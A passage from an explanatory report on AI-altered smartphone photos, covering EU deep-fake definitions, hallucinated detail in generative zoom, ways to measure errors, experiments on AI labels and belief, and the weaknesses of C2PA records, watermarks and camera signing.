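| It is unclear whose impression decides if something is a deep fake | The impression of the foreseeable audience, including its less knowledgeable members |

The first answer is the most important because its non-binding interpretation achieves most of what Meding and Sorge wanted the legislature to do by amendment.

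It remains unclear whether AI changes that a camera makes during capture count as manipulation. The European Commission's example of manipulation is an AI system changing an existing picture or voice recording on human instructions. At the moment of capture, there is no finished picture yet, and nobody has given an instruction beyond pressing the shutter.

The guidelines may have made the enhanced moon picture harder to classify. They distinguish authenticity (how content came about) from truthfulness (whether it is factually correct). Since the legal definition says "authentic or truthful", a picture that fails on one count may meet it. The moon picture is truthful, but most viewers would be mistaken about where its craters came from. Meding and Sorge called such a picture authentic because the moon looks like that. A court that followed the Commission's distinction could disagree, although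 it might also find the added detail too minor to matter.

### What the phone can check for itself

A phone can easily apply the technique test because, as Masud and colleagues point out, its camera software can identify which AI module was active during a shot. The source test is harder to apply, but there are two partial checks.

One way to check for invented content is to shrink the finished picture again and compare it with what the sensor recorded. *Hallucination Score* includes this idea in its definition, counting any content that could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution picture as hallucinated. If a phone added a window to a blank wall, the picture might fail this check. But if a character covers only a few pixels, an 8 and a B may shrink to the same smudge, and then the wrong one would pass.

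Another test is to run the model several times and see where the results differ. Android Authority shows eight versions of one face that the same diffusion algorithm produced, with small random differences in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure. Where the versions disagree, the sensor data clearly did not determine the detail. Repeating the process would take more time and battery power, though, and agreement proves little, because a model that always turns a certain smudge into an 8 will make the same mistake on every run.

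Neither check can establish whether a change affected the meaning. Researchers have built tools that come closer, but they depend on information a phone doesn't have. *VHA* uses an AI model that handles both pictures and text. The model writes questions and answers about the true sharp image, such as the words on a sign, and measures how well each answer fits the enlarged version. This shows what the enlargement lost or changed. The model then writes questions and answers about the enlarged version and compares them with the true image, which shows what the enlargement added.

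In a test of the method, 200 people rated the hallucinations in 540 enlarged pictures. VHA's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.65, while the best of the existing quality measures reached 0.30. In one example, a standard measure of pixel error gave a better score to a version in which a building had turned into a rock formation. A faster version of VHA reached a correlation of 0.68, which means that its scores account for slightly less than half of the variation in people's ratings (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

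All these scores come from comparing the enlargement with the true image, which a phone enlarging the distant sign does not have. Even a perfect comparison would not show which details matter to a particular viewer.

A cruder but more practical rule is that the phone could either avoid using its generative model on faces and text or always mark the picture when it does. Google already avoids using its model on people. Text is harder because the phone must recognise it as text before it is legible, but the shape and position of a number plate are often clear even when its characters are not.

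### Measuring errors before the phone goes on sale

In a laboratory, the manufacturer knows the true image. It could print plates with random characters, photograph them at several zoom levels in good and poor light, and ask people to read the results. For each setting, it could publish how many characters were correct, illegible, or legible but wrong. The last figure matters most for disclosure. Repeating the test with the generative step switched off would show how often the model turned illegible characters into wrong ones.

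These figures would be more useful than the average pixel error or general quality score that researchers usually report. If 2 per cent of characters are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a seven-character plate is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent. The test can be small. If a phone reproduces 300 characters without a mistake, its maker can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. That takes 43 plates for each combination of zoom and light. The test should also include ordinary words, since a model may turn an unfamiliar word into a common one.

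For faces, the maker could photograph volunteers up close and at long zoom, then ask strangers to match each zoomed photo to the right close-up from a set showing similar people. A company that excludes people from generative processing should also publish how often its software fails to detect them, because the model will redraw the faces that the software misses.

With published error rates, a regulator could check a setting on the phone instead of judging whether each picture's meaning had changed. A maker whose zoom produced almost no errors up to 20x would have good evidence that its changes were insubstantial in that range, while one whose zoom produced frequent errors at 60x would have to mark every photo taken at that level. Masud and colleagues expect hallucinated content to become more likely as zoom increases, so a cut-off by magnification is plausible, although darkness and distance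 would also matter.

The group photo and the missing passer-by don't need an error rate, because the phone worked as its designers intended. It can record in a few words that it combined faces from different moments or removed a person, so viewers can decide whether that matters to them.

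## Whether labels change what people believe

A note that a phone combined faces from different moments is useful only if viewers notice it, understand it, and then rely less on the picture, at least where the change matters to them. It also should not lead them to trust unlabelled pictures more than is warranted. Studies often mix these outcomes, even though a label can do well on one and badly on another.

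Researchers have mostly tested labels on pictures and videos that AI generated to support a false story, rather than on the much milder case of an ordinary phone photo with a few invented details.

### Noticing the label

Experiments probably overstate how often people notice labels, because participants have little else to look at and expect questions afterwards. On a social media feed, people typically spend only a few seconds on each post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held five focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States, many of whom had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

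People also forget where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Only some saw a credit or an AI label. Participants later remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many believed that even the real photo was synthetic.

Researchers usually report a label's effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. In one German experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of viewers who saw no label would report more belief than the typical viewer who saw one. If only one viewer in five noticed such a label, the average reduction across all viewers would be about 0.05 standard deviations. Google puts its label for long-zoom photos in an "About" panel, so probably fewer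 than one in five viewers notice it.

### What viewers take it to mean

A label's wording affects whether people think somebody meant to deceive them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe earlier research led by Ziv Epstein, in which people correctly connected the terms "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and plain "manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. This is awkward for European labels because the AI Act uses the phrase "artificially generated or manipulated". A visible label that shortened it to "manipulated" would make the daughter who photographed a distant roof look dishonest, even though she only pressed the shutter.

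Viewers may also overestimate how much of a labeled image AI altered. In a study by Altay and Gilardi, readers found true news headlines less credible when they were labeled "AI-generated", because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. Someone who sees an "AI" label on a photo with one redrawn sign could easily assume that AI made the rest of the scene too.

Signed records can cause a different misunderstanding. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues built a mock social media feed with a display based on the C2PA standard. The 595 participants, from Britain and the United States, rated the posts on a five-point scale, first without the display and then with it. Some saw only ordinary records, while others also saw some that were incomplete or invalid.

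An incomplete record lowered trust in an honest news picture by 0.48 points compared with an ordinary record on the same picture, yet a record can be incomplete just because the owner cropped the photo in an app that doesn't support the standard. An invalid record lowered trust in another honest news picture by 1.13 points. Some suspicion is reasonable because the file may have changed after signing, but participants also became less likely to believe the true claim beside the picture. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

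Participants did not realise they were confused. On average they rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5, and changing its icon or terminology made no detectable difference. If a phone maker only asked customers whether its label was clear, they could likewise say yes even if they had misunderstood it.

Explaining why AI was used may help a little. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu on generated news images. People responded better when the organisation said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money or gave only a disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

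### How much labels reduce belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments with images. The researchers showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some participants saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several versions of a label. After an unrelated task to distract them, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

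Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and the "Manipulated" label by 0.27. The second experiment separated information about how the image was made from a warning that it "could mislead people". On average, the phrase "edited or digitally altered", which is closest to what a phone might display, lowered belief in the claim by 0.12 standard deviations and the credibility of the image by 0.24. A statement about AI combined with the warning reduced belief the most, by 0.34.

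Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. This small effect matters less for a phone label, which is meant to inform viewers rather than discourage them from sharing photos.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so the results cannot show whether labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this by showing 24 posts to 1,354 people. The posts combined true and false claims with real and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

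Participants correctly judged 84.9 per cent of posts that paired false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1 per cent when they were not. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They evidently used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true, though it only indicated how the image was made. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the task as identifying false claims.

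The paper measures people's overall ability to separate true claims from false ones with a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. In a choice between one true and one false claim, those scores correspond to picking the true one about 63 and 61 per cent of the time. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels clearly did not improve people's judgement overall. Three quarters of the participants who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

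In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Half the images were real news photographs, and AI had generated or visibly altered the others. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. The similar effects suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful, but this evidence is weaker because the "Misleading" label also stated, in smaller text, that AI had generated the image.

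Results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but changed people's wider attitudes little. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues surveyed 1,601 Americans about messages on public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whatever the label, although most participants believed the labels, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026). In an experiment with more than 400 people, covered by The Debrief, AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so.

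How people respond to labels on AI-written text is a poor guide to how they respond to labels on AI-altered photographs. A good argument for a policy is still good if a machine wrote it, so ignoring the label can be sensible. But a photograph of a dented car is evidence of the dent only because the dent helped to produce the picture, so a label saying that AI altered the photograph can be a reason to doubt it.

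### When people believe the warning and still use the picture

A viewer may notice, understand and believe a label and still rely on the content. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two used a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, and the third used one of a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Actors recorded a real version of each confession, and the researchers made a deepfake version.

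Some participants first read either a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
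| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half the viewers still relied on a confession that never took place. In a control version of the bribery video, where noise covered the incriminating words, only 10.4 per cent judged the official guilty because of the video. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the difference, because even among people who saw a warning and said afterwards that the video was a deepfake, 45 to 54 per cent relied on it, depending on the experiment.

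The groups were small. The figure of 47.1 per cent comes from 34 people, so the true value could easily be 17 points higher or lower. The story was also fictional from the start, so some participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the main finding. Its 1,250 British participants were given a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" lowered guilt ratings by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video did.

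This suggests that a label may not fully correct the impression left by a sharp but unreliable number plate, because someone who has read six clear characters will still have them in mind after learning that a model supplied them. Blurring the characters again, or showing the original blurred image beside them, might work better because it removes the false precision.

### More trust in pictures without labels

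Labels can also affect how people see pictures that don't carry them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines increased readers' belief in headlines without warnings. Readers apparently assumed that those had been checked and found accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the results of the first experiment on a scale from 0 to 1. The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised belief in the rest by 0.011, about a third as much.

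The German experiment tested for the same effect with images by labelling only three of the six AI pictures each participant saw. The labels lowered belief in those pictures by about 0.091 and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

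Other studies only partly support this finding. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with real photographs, but Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. In the C2PA experiment, trust in ordinary records rose by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale when incomplete and invalid records appeared in the same feed. Labels therefore seem to have a real but small effect on how people judge other pictures, at least after brief exposure.

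When some altered photos are labelled, it is reasonable to trust unlabelled ones somewhat more, but not completely. Suppose that 40 of 100 photos are altered and 20 of those are labelled. Before labelling, a viewer who assumed that any given photo was unaltered would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time. After labelling, a viewer who assumes the same of any unlabelled photo is wrong 25 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 80 unlabelled photos are altered.

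More generally, if a is the share of all photos that are altered and c is the share of altered photos that carry a label, the altered share of unlabelled photos is

a(1 − c) / (1 − ac).

The table gives the result for several combinations.

| Share of all photos altered | One in ten altered photos labelled | Half labelled | Nine in ten labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
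| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

If phones come to use generative models for most shots, many altered photos will be unlabelled even if nine in ten carry a label. The unlabelled ones are also unlikely to be a random sample. If manufacturers label only the edits that owners request, the unlabelled edits will mostly be those that phones make automatically, which owners are least likely to know about.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more harm than good. If labels lower belief in the altered pictures that carry them by 0.091 and raise belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019, the effects cancel out when about 17 per cent of altered pictures are labelled. The smaller increase found for unlabelled AI images gives a break-even share of about 11 per cent. Below that share, labelling would on average make people trust altered pictures slightly more. The estimate is crude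 because the experiment labelled half the AI images, and rarer labels might do less to reassure people about unlabelled pictures. But a rule that covered only a few deliberate edits could plausibly result in too few labels to reach the break-even share.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding "Verified" labels to some headlines eliminated the extra trust in headlines without any label, presumably because readers no longer assumed that a missing warning meant approval. This supports Google's decision to attach records to ordinary photos as well as altered ones.

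Such a remedy has its own risk for cameras. A "Verified" label meant that somebody had confirmed the headline, but "Media captured with a camera" is a much weaker claim. Viewers who confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture may take the label as a guarantee of every detail.

### Labels on retouched photographs

Advertising has a longer history of labelling altered images. According to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, a 2012 Israeli law requires labels on retouched images and bans models with a body mass index (weight relative to height) below 18.5. In 2017 France began requiring the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial pictures that software had altered to make a model look thinner. The BBC's *Is she Photoshopped?* gives the maximum penalty as €37,500 or 30 per cent of the cost of creating the advertisement.

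Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements in which retouching changes a person's body shape, size or skin. The Norwegian Consumer Authority says the label is meant to make people aware that the bodies are unrealistic and to discourage advertisers from retouching them.

*A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* covered 15 experiments published before late February 2019 and found that disclaimers did not make women who saw idealised pictures less dissatisfied with their bodies. Women who often compared their appearance with others' became more dissatisfied when a disclaimer specified how the picture had been altered. *Altered Images*, a review by psychologists and philosophers, likewise found that people still aspire to look like a picture they know is unreal, and that a label may strengthen that wish.

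Labels could still help by discouraging retouching, but it is hard to tell whether they have. Zubi (2023) reported in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* that, seven months after the rule began, some brands were using the label but it did not appear on influencers' feeds. Zubi wondered whether influencers had stopped editing their pictures or were editing them discreetly. A regulator cannot tell which without the original photo, so a duty to keep originals would make a labelling duty much easier to enforce.

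The poor results for retouching disclaimers are only weak evidence against labels on camera alterations. A retouching disclaimer is meant to change how a woman feels about her own body, and she can envy a picture without believing it. A label on an enlarged number plate is meant to change a factual belief, and the experiments with AI images show that labels can do this to some extent. The retouching results apply more directly to phones that automatically smooth skin or slim faces. Telling people about those changes probably won't undo the harm, so letting them turn the feature off, or having it off by default, would be a better remedy than a label.

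### True pictures that labels discredit

If labels lower trust in whatever carries them, labelling trivial processing will lower trust in good evidence. Suppose that two of the 20 labelled photos in the earlier example contain an invented detail that matters, while the other 18 just have slightly sharper fur or grass. A viewer who dismisses all 20 avoids two false beliefs but also rejects 18 usable photos.

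Readers in the British news experiment who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photo was authentic. Adena and colleagues did not assign those beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may also have been quicker to suspect its photo. Labels modestly reduced these differences but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the picture's origin.

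Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording does not imply that an image was made with AI, but it also gives viewers less information. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should indicate whether a change matters to the audience, not just describe the technical change. A phone cannot determine what matters to each viewer, but it can identify which part of a picture changed.

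The experiments on warnings also show that falsely calling real footage fake can make viewers rely on it less, though not always. This is part of how the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, could work. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that the real bribery video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to judge the official guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. The same false warning on the real video about eating meat reduced the share only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent, and the drop in average guilt ratings could have been due to chance.

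General warnings can do similar harm even when they don't label a particular video as fake. Telling viewers of the real bribery video that deepfakes exist made them less sure of the official's guilt, but no more likely to think the video was fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports a related experiment, which warned people that at least one of the five videos they would see was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent correctly flagged the deepfake and no other video, while nearly half flagged more than one.

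A label such as "edited with AI tools" creates the same difficulty within a single photo. It tells viewers that something changed but not what, so they may doubt the dent in a car when the phone only redrew the trees behind it. The hearing-aid label "Contains AI" would be even vaguer, and a permanent notice on a phone's packaging would resemble the general warning that Clark and Lewandowsky advise against.

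These experiments tested warnings that seemed to come from a neutral source. People may discount a politician's or landlord's claim that an embarrassing picture is fake because the motive is obvious. But an AI label added by the camera would give the politician or landlord something independent to cite. If a tenant's photo of a damp wall is labelled "edited with AI tools", the landlord could cast doubt on it without proving that the damp was invented. The tenant could rebut this with the unaltered original or a record showing that the AI altered only the window.

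### A small change by the viewer's own phone

The effect sizes found in experiments with AI-generated misinformation shouldn't carry over directly to a phone that redraws a sign in a photo. Most of the photo is real, nobody is trying to deceive, and there may be no caption making a false claim. The owner also remembers the scene, though perhaps not the distant lettering. A label may change the owner's beliefs less because the rest of the photo matches their memory, or more because they had no reason to suspect the phone.

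The closest evidence about partial changes comes from the C2PA experiment, which included composites. When records revealed that a picture was a composite, average trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points on the five-point scale, and people's beliefs moved closer to the truth. But the composites were all deceptive. A composite group photo made to show everyone smiling might lose much less trust, and arguably should.

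In the 2026 study *I'm happy even though it's not real*, participants edited their personal photos with generative AI and then rated how real the results seemed. Changes to the surroundings averaged 4.16 out of 5, and changes to faces averaged 2.80. The ratings suggest that owners care more about faces than backgrounds, which fits the limits that Google and Apple set on altering faces. However, the participants had chosen the edits, so the ratings do not show how they would react to changes they discovered later.

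The findings about how people interpret labels are more likely to apply to device labels than the effect sizes are. In experiments on headlines, AI images and signed records, people confused how something was made with whether it was true, so they will probably do the same with a phone's label. A picture is also likely to keep influencing people after a warning if the invented detail is easy to remember, such as a short number or a face. It is harder to predict whether labels will make people trust unlabelled photos more. Someone who sees an AI label on some of their own pictures might reasonably conclude that the phone didn't alter the others, but that inference is wrong if the maker labels only the edits users request.

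A fairly simple experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could take long-zoom photos of parked cars and show people versions in which the phone had reproduced the number plate correctly or incorrectly. One group would see no label, another "edited with AI tools", and another "AI generated the characters on this plate". Each participant would say whether they would give the number to the police, and what colour the car was. A good label would make people stop relying on the plate while leaving them just as sure of the car's colour. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share who would give the number to the police, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

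## Whether the marks survive sharing and can be trusted

Researchers in a laboratory can make sure that every participant sees the right label. A phone maker loses that control once a photo leaves the phone, because the file then passes through messaging apps, social platforms and browsers, many of them made by other companies.

A mark can fail in three ways. It can get lost before it reaches the viewer. It can be false, because someone attached a valid signature to a picture the camera never took. Or it can be true but leave out what the viewer needs to know, as when "captured with a camera" accompanies a picture containing lettering that the AI invented. Lost and false marks affect every kind of marked picture, including those no camera took. Incomplete marks are a particular problem for cameras that generate detail, and neither more durable marks nor stronger signatures will solve it.

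### From the phone to a stranger's feed

Suppose the daughter photographs the distant roof with a Pixel 10 Pro at 60x. Google's generative model redraws the tiles, and the phone attaches a signed record that Google Photos displays as "edited with AI tools", so the photo is correctly labelled at this point.

The signed record showing that AI altered a photo can be removed in seconds. *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (Android Authority, 2025) describes a test on a 100x zoom photo using exiftool, a common program for editing metadata. The reviewer's first attempt deleted all the metadata, which looks suspicious because real photos normally include a date and a camera model. The second deleted only the signed record and left the date and camera model in place. Neither the phone nor the Content Credentials website then showed any sign of AI. Forging a record was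 harder. When the reviewer swapped the records of a real photo and an AI-edited one, Google Photos flagged the information as "missing, modified, or unrecognized", because the hash in the record no longer matched the pixels.

A C2PA record is hard to transfer to another file but easy to delete. It works well for proving that a photo is genuine, since an honest photographer wants to keep the proof, but badly for disclosing AI, because the people it would expose have the strongest reason to delete it.

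People also lose records by accident. A reporter at The Decoder, a technology news site, downloaded a video from OpenAI's Sora generator in two ways. The file kept its record when the reporter used Sora's download button but lost it when the reporter used the browser's "Save as" command.

The daughter now sends the photo to her aunt. If the record is still in the file and the aunt uses Google Messages on an Android phone, she can read it. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reported in September that users can press and hold a photo, video or sound message, tap "Info" and scroll down to "How this was made". The web version does not offer this. The aunt has no reason to look if she is only admiring the roof. Sood also warns that a missing record does not mean a file is authentic or unedited.

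WhatsApp is testing a different approach for its channels, which broadcast posts to followers. Administrators can label AI-generated photos and videos themselves, according to *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts* (Agarwal, 2026), but this won't help if they don't know that the camera used AI to alter what it recorded.

The aunt then posts the photo on a social platform, where the record is unlikely to survive. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters uploaded a Sora video with a valid record to eight platforms, all of which removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

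A platform can still label a file if it reads the record before discarding it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content in autumn 2025, using 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. An Adobe executive who works on C2PA told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

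In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

IPTC attributes some of these failures to mismatched formats. Meta's AI tool described the source of its images in ordinary photo metadata. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put the same description inside a C2PA record, and Pinterest detected OpenAI's version but missed Google's. For the same reason, the daughter's photo could go unlabelled even with a flawless record.

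If only one viewer in five notices a displayed label, the best platforms in the March test would inform about 13 per cent of viewers, and Instagram about 3 per cent. These tests used wholly AI-generated content, so the rates could differ for camera photos with a few generated details.

Once a platform removes the record from every photo, a missing record no longer helps a viewer tell whether a photo was doctored. To check, the viewer would need the file from before the upload.

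Instagram has since put more of the responsibility on the people who post, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2 December 2026). Under the new rule, Meta may stop recommending an unlabelled AI image that people could reasonably mistake for a real photo (KBY Technologies, *Instagram AI Label Rules*). The aunt might break this rule without knowing it.

Anyone who wants to check a photo now has several places to do so:

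| Where | What it shows | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Photos | How a device or app made the file | Not in the web version |
| Google Messages | The same kind of history for photos, video and sound | Only on Android |
| Content Credentials website | The signed record | The viewer must have a file that still contains it |
| Gemini, Google's AI assistant | C2PA records and Google's watermark | The viewer must upload the file and ask |
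| LinkedIn and Pinterest | A label on some AI content | Missed a third of test posts in March 2026 |

### California's duty for platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, show users whether AI generated the content, and let them inspect the data directly, according to the National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026). The duty applies to public social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and to stand-alone search engines, if they had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year.

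The duty covers data that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Both C2PA records and IPTC's photo metadata should qualify, so a platform could no longer justify reading only one of them.

The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 banned platforms from stripping signatures and data about the device or system that made the content. The law enacted that October bans only knowing removal, and only to the extent that keeping the signatures and data is technically feasible. Platforms routinely compress uploads to save space, and some will probably argue that they cannot keep a valid signature when they do. They could still copy the information into a new record or display it beside the picture.

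The July version applied to advertising networks, web browsers and messaging platforms in general. The final wording covers only mass-messaging platforms, which might include a WhatsApp channel with thousands of followers but probably not a family chat. The aunt could therefore receive a file that has already lost its record and post it on a platform that obeys the law, and strangers would still have no record to inspect.

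### What a watermark adds

The EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark as well as metadata, and the watermark may survive when a platform discards the metadata. A review of the main systems by the public broadcasters' association EBU (2026) found that OpenAI's images now also carry Google's SynthID, while Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. Apple has also announced support for SynthID, and iClarified (2026) says Apple will add it to most edited images.

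These watermarks can fail after fairly ordinary changes. Heavy compression or filters can defeat SynthID, and the EBU found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image when someone photographed it on a screen. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

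The daughter's photo may not have a watermark at all. Google introduced SynthID in Google Photos for pictures that owners edit with its Reimagine tool, and Apple also describes SynthID as a mark for edited images. If makers watermark only the edits that owners request, a photo in which the camera redrew a roof by itself will have no watermark as a backup when its metadata disappears.

A watermark can't easily record that a model enlarged the whole frame 60 times, because it holds too little data. A device maker could instead store a short identifier in it that links to a full record online, but someone would then have to maintain a database of people's photo records for many years.

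Few people can read a watermark without the right detector. Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026, after California and the EU introduced new rules on detection. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own AI tool. An insurer who doesn't know which phone took a photo might have to try several detectors, and a negative result would not prove that the photo was unaltered by AI.

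A genuine watermark can also mislead. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photo could use an AI editor to change a patch of sky, then point to the resulting watermark. The watermark would be accurate, but viewers might think the whole picture was fake. A signed record showing that only the sky was changed would help rebut the accusation, if it was still attached to the photo.

### The Nikon failure

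Nikon introduced signed photos on its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. Eight days later it confirmed a fault in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that the camera would sign the combined image even if one of the pictures came from a camera without the authentication feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

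Nikon suspended the service and then invalidated every certificate it had issued. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, it told owners that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so honest photographers lost their proof too. The fault had existed since the launch, so Nikon could not identify an earlier period when every signature was safe.

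Revoking the certificates did not immediately stop the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Common checking tools also still accepted the pug picture, because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack switched that check on, the picture failed, as it should have. Nikon could not change those tools. Horshack asked the developers of one to make the check automatic.

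A year later the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and it had not returned by early December 2026.

Horshack found a feature that used the signing key on a picture from elsewhere, so he did not need to break the cryptography or steal the key. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed a particular file. To conclude that the camera recorded the scene, a viewer must also trust every feature that can alter the picture before signing, and the program that checks the signature.

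A software mistake let a Nikon camera sign material that its sensor had not recorded, and a phone with generative zoom signs such material by design.

### Signing from the sensor onward

The security firm ElcomSoft compromised earlier authentication systems from Canon and Nikon by extracting private signing keys from the cameras' firmware, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025). Anyone with such a key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer. A security chip like the Pixel's makes keys much harder to extract, but it cannot verify that the picture it signs came from the lens.

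Jang focuses on the connection between the sensor and the processor, which in most devices has no encryption or authentication. Someone with the right hardware could feed a fake video through it, and the phone would process the video as its own recording. A signing app can certify only the pixels it receives. Google (2025) acknowledges a related limit of the Pixel's system, whose claims depend on "the integrity of the application and the OS", and therefore on current security updates.

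Jang proposes protecting the picture from the sensor to the finished file:

1. The sensor and the processor prove their identities to each other, so that the phone rejects a substitute sensor.
2. The sensor encrypts each frame and adds a code that reveals any change.
3. It also numbers the frames, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine one and play it back later.
4. An isolated part of the processor develops the picture and signs it, out of reach of the phone's operating system.

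Jang's design produces an ordinary C2PA file, whose record can include how the phone protected the picture on the way. Unlike Apple's Reference Image, the design would work without a company's servers and with existing C2PA viewers, though it needs new hardware in each phone.

Neither design can stop a photographer from photographing a screen. Jang's design also does not rule out generative processing. If the maker ran its zoom model inside the isolated part of the processor, the phone would protect and sign the invented tiles along with the real ones. Apple avoids this by limiting what its servers may do to a reference image.

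### True marks that leave out the invention

Better security makes an incomplete mark more persuasive. The Android Authority reviewer, who had examined the Pixel's records closely, called the words "Media captured with a camera" a sign that a photo is "as real as it could be". Google labels photos that use its generative long zoom, so that reading is fairly reasonable on a Pixel. On another maker's phone, the same words could appear on a photo of the moon with craters the phone had added, if the company classed its enhancement as ordinary processing.

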